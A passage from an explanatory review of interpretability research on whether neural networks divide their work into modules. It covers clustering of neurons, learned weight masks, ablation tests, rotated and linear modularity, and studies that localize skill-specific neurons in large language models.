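| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | – | 1.91 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | – |

All five importance statistics are significantly above chance. But in three of the five networks the average effect is below 1, so a typical group mattered less than a random one. In those networks, a minority of very important groups produced the high F.

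The VGG-16 results show that a group of neurons can be necessary without being specialized by class. The network's groups were more important than random ones, but removing them hurt the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. This could happen if a group detected edges, for example, because recognizing almost any class would require it. The best-image scores fit this explanation, since they were above chance in every network tested except the small convolutional one. Neurons in the same cluster seem to share input features more than they share a role in recognizing a particular class.

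A cluster of near-identical neurons would also get a high best-image score, even if it did nothing a person would call a subtask. Hod and colleagues tried to rule this out by retraining the CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or weight penalties, which should leave fewer duplicates. They reported that many of the scores stayed above chance. However, every published figure for the retrained networks is the same in the ablation results as in the best-image results. This is probably a copying error, so the check is weak evidence.

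In their most intuitive example, networks add two half-width digits placed side by side. Almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one side of the image, and did so more than random groups of neurons did.

A companion paper, *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The numbers above support a weaker claim, that clustering finds some groups worth a closer look. Hod and colleagues themselves recommend clustering as a screening tool, since their tests don't identify what any group does.

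### Grouping neurons by their inputs or by their effects

Neurons that respond to the same input can affect the output differently, so grouping neurons by input can produce different groups than grouping them by effect. In a weather network, for example, two neurons might both respond to falling temperature, while one raises the frost score and the other lowers the flood score.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested how much this matters in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*. They trained 270 MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. Their upstream measures compare how two neurons' activations vary across images or respond to small changes in the pixels, and their downstream measures compare the neurons' effects on the outputs or the loss. For each measure, they searched for the clusters with the highest Q.

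The upstream measures usually grouped neurons in similar ways, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the upstream and downstream groupings. Training reduced this mismatch only slightly. MNIST may not have a natural modular solution, and networks trained on more structured tasks might show better agreement. Still, finding that a cluster of neurons responds to the same thing is weak evidence that removing the cluster would disable one function.

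Dropout raised Q more than any other regularization that Lange and colleagues tried, because it made the neurons in each cluster behave almost like copies of each other. They suggest that this duplication may also explain why dropout made weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, part of that clusterability comes from duplicated neurons rather than groups of neurons doing separate jobs.

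### Learning a mask for one subtask

One can also start from a job and look for the weights that do it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network on a full task, froze its weights and then learned which ones it could do without on a single subtask. Each weight wᵢ gets a switch bᵢ that is either 0 or 1, so the network uses bᵢwᵢ in its place. The switch is on with probability

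P(bᵢ = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)),

where lᵢ is a number that training can adjust. It starts high enough to keep each weight about 90% of the time. Training then minimizes

error on the subtask + α(l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ),

which pushes every switch towards off unless the subtask needs that weight. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the method calculates the adjustments from a smooth approximation to it. At the end, it keeps the weights whose probability is above one half. These form the "mask" for the subtask.

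If the penalty α is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights and seem to overlap more than they should. If it is too high, the masks remove weights that the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task and raising α until accuracy began to drop, then lowering it slightly.

Keeping only the weights a mask selects shows whether they are enough for the subtask, and removing only those weights shows whether the network needs them. Csordás and colleagues used these tests to check whether networks use different weights for different functions, which they call specialization, and the same weights each time they perform the same function, which they call reuse.

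To test specialization, they trained a network to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. Both operations used the same input and output neurons. To test reuse, they trained another network to compute a + b and c + d, also modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. This network could in principle have learned one adder and used it for both pairs. The table gives the accuracy of their feedforward networks. Guessing would score about 1%.

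| Change to the network | Addition | Multiplication | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the weights for addition, or for a + b | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| Remove those weights | 13% | 69% | 20% | 94% |
| Keep only the weights for multiplication, or for c + d | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Remove those weights | 20% | 17% | 92% | 21% |

The removal tests don't give a double dissociation between addition and multiplication. Removing the addition weights spares much of multiplication, but removing the multiplication weights ruins both. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, removing either set left accuracy at 6% or lower on both operations. The tests that keep weights, taken alone, would make the two operations seem perfectly separate, because with only the addition weights left, the network usually adds even when the input tells it to multiply.

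The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. These overlap figures are hard to interpret, though, because the multiplication mask kept about 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask. Even if every addition weight were also a multiplication weight, the shared weights would be only 1/3.8, or 26%, of the weights that appear in at least one mask. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on changes in accuracy.

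### Two copies of the same function

The weights for the two sums separate much more cleanly than those for addition and multiplication, even though both sums use the same operation. In the LSTM, the separation was nearly perfect. Removing the weights for a + b left it with 2% accuracy on that sum and 100% on the other. So a double dissociation can show that two parts are separate without showing that they perform different operations.

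The method can detect reuse. Csordás and colleagues edited a trained network by hand so that its hidden layers received identical signals from both pairs of numbers, and the two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

A third experiment used 11 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. A network could handle a new version by learning a new first layer to undo the rearrangement and reusing everything after it. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on one version at a time, froze the weights that version used and left the rest free for the next. While the network had spare capacity, under 20% of the weights were shared with earlier versions, although nearly all the weights after the first layer could have been.

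They suspect that networks struggle to learn routing. To reuse one adder for both pairs of numbers, a network has to bring each pair to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place. Ordinary weights have to move information and transform it at the same time, so learning a second adder may be easier. An auditor who finds a part responsible for an ability therefore can't assume it is the only one.

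Image classifiers also appeared to have separate weights for separate classes. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on all ten. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by nearly 100% for some classes in the much deeper ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. When airplanes were the missing class, the network tended to misclassify them as birds or ships, whose images often have similar blue backgrounds.

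Hod and colleagues may have found weaker class effects because they removed clusters chosen without reference to classes, whereas Csordás and colleagues searched, for each class, for weights that the other classes didn't need. The way the masks were trained may also explain the loss of accuracy on airplanes. The network kept its airplane output during mask training, but the data contained no airplanes, so answering "airplane" was always wrong. Training could have lowered the error by selecting a mask that suppresses this answer. If it did, the loss of accuracy would overstate how many weights serve only airplanes.

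### When a mask creates the function it finds

Choosing which weights to keep is a form of learning. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) started with a large image classifier with random weights and, without changing any of them, selected a subset that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Nobody would say that the random network already had a module for recognizing photographs, so a mask that performs a subtask well doesn't prove that the original network performed it the same way.

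To check whether a mask had created a new computation, Csordás and colleagues applied it to only half of a network's layers. If it had, the masked half would probably have stopped working properly with the unmasked half. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, the exception being when they masked the early layers of a very large network on the double-addition task. They also trained masks only on examples from the original task, so the easiest solution was to select weights that already did the job.

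Removal tests are less open to this objection. The search chooses weights that perform one subtask, and nothing trains the remaining weights to perform the other. If they can still do so, the original network probably had some separation between the two subtasks.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied both tests to more complex models. In one task, a model had to find the odd one out among four images, three of which showed one shape inside another and touching it. The researchers trained a mask to find the weights used for the "inside" rule. They then compared the model's accuracy on odd images that broke only the "inside" rule and on those that broke only the "touching" rule. If the model computes the rules separately, it should be more accurate on the first kind of image when only the mask's weights are kept, and more accurate on the second when they are removed.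 A model that had learned only the combination should do equally well on both.

They found such separation in many vision and language models, though most did not divide the task perfectly. Language models already trained on general text showed it more consistently. The masks had to learn something slightly new, because an image with one shape inside another but not touching it was the odd one out when the model first learned the task, but counted as following the rule during mask training. The removal results are therefore the more convincing evidence.

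### Backup pathways

A removal test can miss a part's role when the network has backups, as the double-addition networks did. When Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden-layer weights for one sum but left the input and output layers intact, the network still got about 90% of the answers right on both sums. The hidden layers apparently contained several subnetworks that could each do the addition.

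When they also restricted the input and output layers to the weights kept by a mask for the full task, accuracy on the affected sum fell to 7% in the feedforward network. So the backups seem to depend on connections the network doesn't need for the full task. Dropout encourages such backups, and Lepori and colleagues trained their vision models without it because it makes networks more robust to the removal of subnetworks.

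The usual remedy is to remove parts in combination. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared damaging one element at a time with damaging several at once in a small network that plays an arcade game. They point out that functions often depend on groups of elements acting together. The computation needed to test combinations grows quickly, since 16 clusters already form 120 pairs and 65,536 possible combinations. Removing neurons also can't separate jobs that use the same neurons, which is why Saha and colleagues remove directions in a network's activity instead (see "Modules that do not line up with single neurons").

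### How far apart two halves must be

In the two-part networks that Béna and Goodman built, two of the three measures of specialization began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the cross-connections remained. The third measure uses masks. They learned a mask for each digit that keeps 5% of the network's weights, and counted how many of these lie in each half. For the left half, if m is the share of the left digit's mask that lies there and m′ is the share of the right digit's mask, then

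specialization = (m − m′)/(m + m′).

If the left half contains 90% of the left digit's mask and 10% of the right digit's mask, its specialization is 0.8. This measure started to rise sooner than the others, but it stayed low until fewer than about 11% of the cross-connections remained.

Training a new output layer directly on one half would be simpler, but it wouldn't reliably show which digits that half can recognize. They found that this gave excellent results even when the half's internal weights were random, because the new layer could do the recognition itself. So they first forced the signal through just five neurons, enough to carry the identity of a digit but not much of the image. As with masks, the test is only informative if the part added for measurement can't do the task alone.

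Specialization can also change while a network runs. In the 2025 version of the study, Béna and Goodman measured it at each time step. With many cross-connections, specialization dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate. When only one digit was visible, both halves began to specialize in that digit. A module's specialization score therefore depends on when the experimenter measures it.

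A low score may also mean that the experimenter tested for the wrong division of labor. When each half had its own output, one half often made all the decisions while the other supplied information. The deciding half could recognize both digits, so it counted as unspecialized even though the two halves had different roles.

### Specialization from scarce connections

In Béna and Goodman's networks, scarce connections encouraged specialization between built-in halves. Shi, Ouyang and Qian found something similar without them in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026). They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from the same pair of numbers, using a penalty that pushes weights to zero.

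They tested each weight by switching it off instead of learning masks. They measured the damage to each calculation and kept the highest-scoring weights for each. Without the penalty, the kept weights made up about a quarter of the total and only partly preserved their calculation. With a strong penalty, a much smaller share preserved it almost completely and did worse on the others. Specialization was mostly in the later layers. Each weight got a score that was higher the more its importance was concentrated on one calculation. The median score in the last hidden layer was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with it, while the calculations still largely shared the first layer.

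Each calculation had its own output neurons, which probably helped keep the calculations separate. In Csordás and colleagues' experiments, separate inputs and outputs also kept the two sums apart. Shi and colleagues could also reuse the extracted parts without retraining, reconnecting them by hand to compute a(a + b).

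## Modules that do not line up with single neurons

Whether a network's neurons divide up its work can depend on the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. In 2019 a group of neuroscientists trained 256 recurrent networks, whose neurons keep updating one another over time, on 20 tasks like those used in animal experiments. One task was to report the direction of a stimulus, another was to report the opposite direction, and a third was to report the stronger of two stimuli.

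The neuroscientists varied the architecture, the starting weights and the penalties on weights and activity, but the activation function mattered most, for reasons they could not explain. Softplus and ReLU never give negative outputs and have no upper limit. More than 80% of the networks using them formed more than five clusters of neurons, each involved mainly in a few related tasks. Tanh gives outputs between −1 and 1. With tanh, or a version that turns its negative values into zero, about 80% of the networks had only two clusters, the fewest the clustering method could return.

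A network's computation can have separate parts even when its neurons don't form clusters. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) studied how the pattern of activity across all neurons changes over time in similar networks. For example, a network reused the same ring of stable activity patterns, one for each direction, in all tasks that involved remembering a direction. Shared pieces like this ring appeared in every network design they tried, and clusters of neurons implemented them when activations had to be positive.

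Driscoll and colleagues' networks shared these pieces even when they were large and had plenty of spare neurons, whereas Csordás and colleagues' double-addition networks learned two separate adders. One likely reason is that Driscoll and colleagues' tasks all used the same inputs and outputs, so a network could reuse a piece without learning to bring information to it from elsewhere.

### Two signals rotated by 45 degrees

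A network can keep two computations separate without giving either one its own neurons. Suppose a weather network represents evidence for frost, f, and evidence for flood, g, which vary independently. In the simplest arrangement, neuron 1 carries f and neuron 2 carries g. If we plot neuron 1's activation on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical axis, a change in f moves the point horizontally and a change in g moves it vertically.

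Now rotate everything by 45 degrees, so that

neuron 1 = 0.71(f − g)
neuron 2 = 0.71(f + g).

Apart from the scale, this is the earlier mixture of f + g and f − g. The next layer can still recover both signals, but switching off either neuron damages both warnings, so someone looking at individual neurons would find no modules.

Removing a direction instead of a neuron damages only one of the two warnings. If we subtract the average of the two activations from each, only the flood signal remains. If we replace both activations with their average, only the frost signal remains. This is a double dissociation between two directions, even though both neurons are equally involved in both warnings.

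### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues turned this idea into three definitions, each looser than the one before. They take the list of activations h in one layer and look for a matrix Q that turns it into a new list, z = Qh. They then divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder for everything else. If removing each block damages its own function and spares the other, the network is modular at the level that Q belongs to:

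- Unit-level modularity allows Q only to reorder the neurons, so each block is simply a set of neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity allows Q to rotate the activations, which keeps all lengths and angles the same.
- Linear modularity also allows Q to stretch and skew them, provided that the operation can be undone and the stretching stays within a limit.

Reordering is a special case of rotation, and rotation is a special case of a linear map, so a network that is modular at one level is also modular at the looser levels. The first weather network is modular at the unit level, while the rotated one is modular only at the orthogonal level and looser.

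A third version passes only at the linear level. Let neuron 1 = f + 0.71g and neuron 2 = 0.71g, so that the frost and flood directions are 45 degrees apart instead of 90. Rotation preserves this angle, so it can't put the two directions on separate axes. Switching off neuron 1 disables only the frost warning, but switching off neuron 2 disables the flood warning and also changes the result of the frost calculation, neuron 1 − neuron 2, from f to f + 0.71g. A skewed map separates the signals by using (neuron 1 − neuron 2) as one coordinate and neuron 2 as the other. We can then set either coordinate to zero, undo the map, and lose only one signal.

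Allowing linear maps makes sense because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can use a skewed direction as easily as a single neuron.

### The double dissociation index

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two simple readouts. One was meant to produce the answers to task A from the first block alone, and the other the answers to task B from the second block alone. The researchers then ran the original network on new trials. At every time step, they applied Q, set one block to zero, undid Q and let the network continue.

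Training Q this way rewards a block for containing enough to do its own task, not for being useless to the other task, so the ablation is mostly a separate test. It isn't entirely separate because the researchers checked Q every 100 rounds of training and kept the version that appeared to cause the most selective damage.

They summarize the result as

DDI = min(a, b) − max(c, d),

or 0 if this is negative. Here a and b are the losses of accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations are meant to damage, and c and d are the losses on the tasks they are meant to spare. The index is therefore the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended one.

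In one experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and color, plus a cue for which to report. Their average accuracy with a linear map was as follows.

| Block removed | Motion | Color |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6, which gives 0.314 − 0.036 ≈ 0.28. This is a fairly clean separation, even though the index is supposed to approach 1, because guessing gives 50% on this task and a network reduced to guessing can lose only about 37 points. Sets of neurons and rotations both scored close to zero at every block size tried, so these networks resemble the third weather network.

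The remainder matters to both tasks, so neither the motion block nor the color block performs its task alone. Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence, and another for color. Each accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in its evidence, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a point. A researcher can evidently read information from a direction that the network's accuracy hardly depends on.

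### Softplus and tanh networks compared

Saha and colleagues also returned to the kind of network from 2019, training networks of 256 neurons on 11 of the tasks. They concentrated on two that have no computation in common, reporting the opposite of a stimulus's direction and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. For each neuron they computed

(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B),

where V_A and V_B measure how much the neuron's activity varies across trials of each task. They called a neuron specialized if the result was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that it varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other. By this measure 74% of softplus neurons were specialized, but only 30% of tanh neurons. The table gives the double dissociation index.

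| Level | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh networks had some specialized neurons, but removing them did at least as much unintended as intended damage. Searching for a better way to assign neurons to the tasks raised the index only to 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear double dissociation. The tanh networks were therefore modular in a way that no division of their neurons would show. Even with the rotation, though, they separated the two tasks less cleanly than the softplus networks.

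The softplus score falls slightly from the orthogonal to the linear level, so the search does not always find the best map. A score around 0.7 is still well above chance. An answer counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random directions would be right about a fifth of the time.

### Content and style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues learned Q for image and language models from matched examples. For images, they redrew 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, then trained one block to give similar values to images of the same scene and the other to give similar values to images in the same style. For language, they trained one block to match paraphrases and the other to match sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words.

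The blocks were tested by retrieval. Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The table's "style ratio" compares how often an image's 99 nearest neighbors share its style when they are found using the style block and when they are found using the content block. The "content ratio" is the equivalent for content, and a ratio of 1 means no separation. For language, each score is 1 minus the ratio of the wrong block's success rate to the right block's, so 0 means no separation and 1 is perfect. The image model is Swin-Base and the language model is GPT-2 XL.

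| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio | Grammar score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-level | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Several other families of image models gave similar results. The main exception was the ResNets, whose ratios stayed close to 1 even with a linear map. The grammar result is more surprising than the meaning result because paraphrases often share words, while the sentences with matching grammar shared very few.

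These results are weaker evidence of modularity than those from the recurrent networks. The paper's abstract describes content and style, and grammar and meaning, as separating under ablation, but the experiments on these models measured retrieval. Retrieval shows that a map can sort the information in a layer into two blocks, but not that removing the content block would stop the model from recognizing objects while leaving it able to judge textures. The model may not use the information in a block, since the most informative single directions in the motion and color networks were almost irrelevant to their answers. Saha and colleagues name removing a block and testing the model's behavior as a natural next step.

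### How much freedom the map may have

A linear map on 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, which may be enough freedom for an optimizer to find "modules" in any network.

The limit on stretching is one safeguard. The condition number measures this stretching as the largest factor by which the map stretches any direction, divided by the smallest. For two equally strong signals in two neurons, at an angle θ to each other, the map that puts them on separate axes has a condition number of 1/tan(θ/2). This is 2.4 for signals 45 degrees apart and about 115 for signals one degree apart. Signals one degree apart are separable in theory, but a little noise in the activations would hide the difference between them.

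In some of Saha and colleagues' experiments, the condition number reached about 10,000, which in the two-neuron case would separate signals that were only about a hundredth of a degree apart. With many neurons, such a high number might only mean that the map stretched some directions that hardly matter. They found separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so separation doesn't seem to depend on extreme stretching.

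They also tested whether the freedom to choose a map could produce a high index by itself. In the motion and color networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.26. For each network they made 100 random maps with the same amounts of stretching but different orientations, and these averaged 0.0009. This is a weak control because the random maps were not optimized. They then shuffled the correct answers among the trials and learned new maps, which had an average index of 0.01.

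However, shuffled answers contain nothing for a map to find, so they don't show what a flexible map might do with two real computations that are tangled together. The best controls for this are pairs of tasks that ought to overlap. In one pair, the network reported the stronger of two stimuli, with and without a delay between them. In the other, it made the same comparison with and without distracting stimuli that it was cued to ignore. Across all tested settings of the linear map, the highest index for either pair was 0.05 in softplus networks and practically zero in tanh networks.

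The method failed in the same way when Saha and colleagues tried to separate an image's exact content from its category, using handwritten digits. It should fail there, because knowing the exact content of a picture of a 7 includes knowing that it is a 7. So linear modularity is at least a property that a network can lack. Repeating the retrieval test on untrained versions of the image and language models would also help, because content and style might already be partly separable in the pixels, in which case training would explain less of the separation.

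Auditors must also name two functions and supply examples of each before the search begins, so the method can confirm a suspected division but can't discover an unexpected one. It compares only two functions at a time, and a clean split between two of the 11 tasks doesn't mean the network has 11 modules.

### The case for single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that single neurons are much easier to understand than most of their colleagues thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that feed-forward neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned list. In October Cammarata wrote that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function,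 about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained.

According to Cammarata, many neurons look polysemantic because the range of things they detect expands from one starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its triggers were unrelated. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1, the source of the neuron for cat faces and car fronts, with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and data. At least 99% of the new version's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's.

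The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines, so its number of jobs depends partly on how weak a response counts. Tigges and colleagues used a more objective test. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron, and a judge model given only that description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions are therefore informative, but telling a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy.

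Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact. So even when neurons are interpretable, a single neuron may not be the right thing to remove.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), however, reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main directions of variation in the activations explain the network more completely than its neurons do and are easier to interpret. This is weak evidence about recent models, and Cammarata agrees that the late layers of early classifiers were messy. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a more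 general concern about the choice of test data in the Goodfire studies by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not look simple in the unexpected situations that safety researchers care about most. inneratom-ai plans a labeling study to test the 90% claim.

Cammarata and Saha and colleagues can both be right. Suppose four neurons in a language model respond to plural animals ("dogs"), singular animals ("dog"), plural tools ("hammers") and singular tools ("hammer"). Each neuron has one easily named job. But they can't be sorted into a grammar group and a meaning group, because each carries information about both.

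Two orthogonal directions do the sorting perfectly. The plural neurons minus the singular ones give grammatical number, and the animal neurons minus the tool ones give the kind of thing. This model would score zero at the unit level and pass at the orthogonal level, even though all of its neurons are monosemantic.

The two groups of researchers also measured different things. In transformers, Saha and colleagues' "units" are coordinates of the residual stream at a late layer, whereas the late-2026 studies examine the hidden neurons of feed-forward layers. Residual stream coordinates are largely arbitrary, so it is not very surprising that grammar and meaning don't line up with them. The tanh networks are better evidence that actual neurons can mix separate computations. But the neurons that Tigges and colleagues studied use the SiLU activation function, which, like softplus, has no upper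 limit, so they may have more in common with neurons in the softplus networks than with those in the tanh networks.

Single neurons have the practical advantage of not requiring a learned map. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. An auditor who wants to remove a whole skill would still need to know which neurons belong to it, and whether large language models have such skill-specific sets of neurons is a separate question.

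## Separate neurons for separate skills in large language models

A dense language model sends every token through all the parameters of each layer. The design does not reserve some neurons for arithmetic and others for grammar, but training might still lead neurons to specialize this way. The strongest evidence that it does comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which found that tasks of the same general kind depend on overlapping sets of neurons, while tasks of different kinds depend on mostly different ones. Earlier searches gave weaker or mixed results, partly because of their methods for choosing neurons.

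### Sorting neurons into groups after training

MoEfication, a 2022 method, groups the neurons in each feed-forward layer of a trained dense model based on correlations among them. The groups resemble the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, but the grouping doesn't change the weights or what the model computes.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, used MoEfication to test whether such groups have their own functions in T5, a dense language model. They set 576 small problems with two possible answers, such as telling apart two senses of a word or spotting a false fact, and scored each neuron by how well its highest activation separated the two answers. For each problem, they checked whether the top 1% of neurons in a layer were concentrated in particular groups. For factual knowledge, 21% of the groups held significantly more top neurons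 than chance predicts, compared with 6% of randomly formed groups. The grouping mattered less for word senses, where the figures were 34% and 25%.

They then added noise to the top-scoring tenth of the groups in the last four layers, about 3% of all groups. Average accuracy on a set of language-understanding tests fell by nearly 30%, to the level of guessing. This shows that the groups were important, but they may have been important for everything the model does, since they didn't test whether it could still tell word senses apart or recognize facts.

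### Tests borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most reliably between the two. These units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not feed-forward neurons. Setting them to zero severely impaired the language abilities of all ten models tested, while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect.

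AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They looked for social understanding units by comparing stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialized reasoning units in only three of ten models, and specialized social units in four of ten.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters and had more discouraging results. Removing the units the method selected did no more damage than removing random ones. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the units that responded least did significantly more damage. Removing units selected for mathematics also hurt performance on social tasks more than removing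 units selected for social tasks.

Even the language result may be an artifact of how the units were selected. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a few units in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A search for large differences tends to pick out these units, and setting them to zero damages the model in general. A random control wouldn't reveal the problem, because a random sample contains few of these units.

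### Attribution patching

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, using a method called attribution patching. It starts with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The quantity of interest is how strongly the model prefers the right verb for the first prompt,

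L = score for "are" − score for "is".

The model processes both prompts, and the researchers record every neuron's activation each time. They also compute each neuron's gradient, which is how fast L rises as that neuron's activation increases. This is the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights. A neuron's attribution is then

(activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient.

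Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.4. Its attribution is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so replacing the activation of 2.0 with 0.5 should reduce the preference for "are" by about 0.6. A neuron that responds strongly to plurals but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so its attribution is also zero. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's attributions over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

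Measuring these effects exactly would take a separate run of the model for every neuron. Attribution patching estimates them all at once, but it assumes that L changes linearly with the activation. This simple version is often inaccurate, so Hanna and colleagues used a refined version that computes the gradient at several points between the two prompts. The refined version is still better at ranking parts of a model than at estimating the size of their effects.

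The choice of prompts also limits what the method can find. If a neuron helps the model read the sentence but does the same thing for both prompts, its attribution is zero, no matter how much the answer depends on it. Han and colleagues also measured neurons only at the last token before the answer, so the method misses what neurons do at earlier words.

### Results for 46 tasks

The study covered six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Its 46 tasks fall into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks:

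- Language: eight tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject.
- Formal reasoning: 20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code.
- Physical reasoning: nine tasks, such as judging whether an object floats.
- Social reasoning: nine tasks, such as inferring how someone feels.

A task counted only if the model got both prompts right in at least 60% of the task's pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

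Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of top neurons they share divided by the number in either task's top set. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm that used only these overlaps and was set to form four groups came close to recovering the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

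To check that the neurons affect behavior, the researchers disturbed the top neurons for one task while the model did another. They set each neuron to the activation it would have had on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they weren't.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
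|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The separation also holds in the other direction. Disturbing neurons from other domains lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points and on the formal tasks by 1.9. The separation appeared in each of the six models, so no single model accounts for the averages.

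The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where disturbing the domain's neurons did more damage within the domain than outside it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The overall figure of 25.9 points is also weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations of tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 points.

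### How much do tasks in the same domain share?

An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks with 2,000 top neurons each share about 460 of them, or 23% of each set. Even within a domain, most of a task's critical neurons are therefore not critical for a typical other task, and the nine physical tasks do not all use one block of "physical reasoning neurons."

Two tasks from different domains share about 120 of their 2,000 neurons, while random sets of that size would share about two. The domains are therefore less separate than a figure of 3.0% might suggest.

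The separation is clearest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues widened the selection, the two kinds of overlap moved closer together.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
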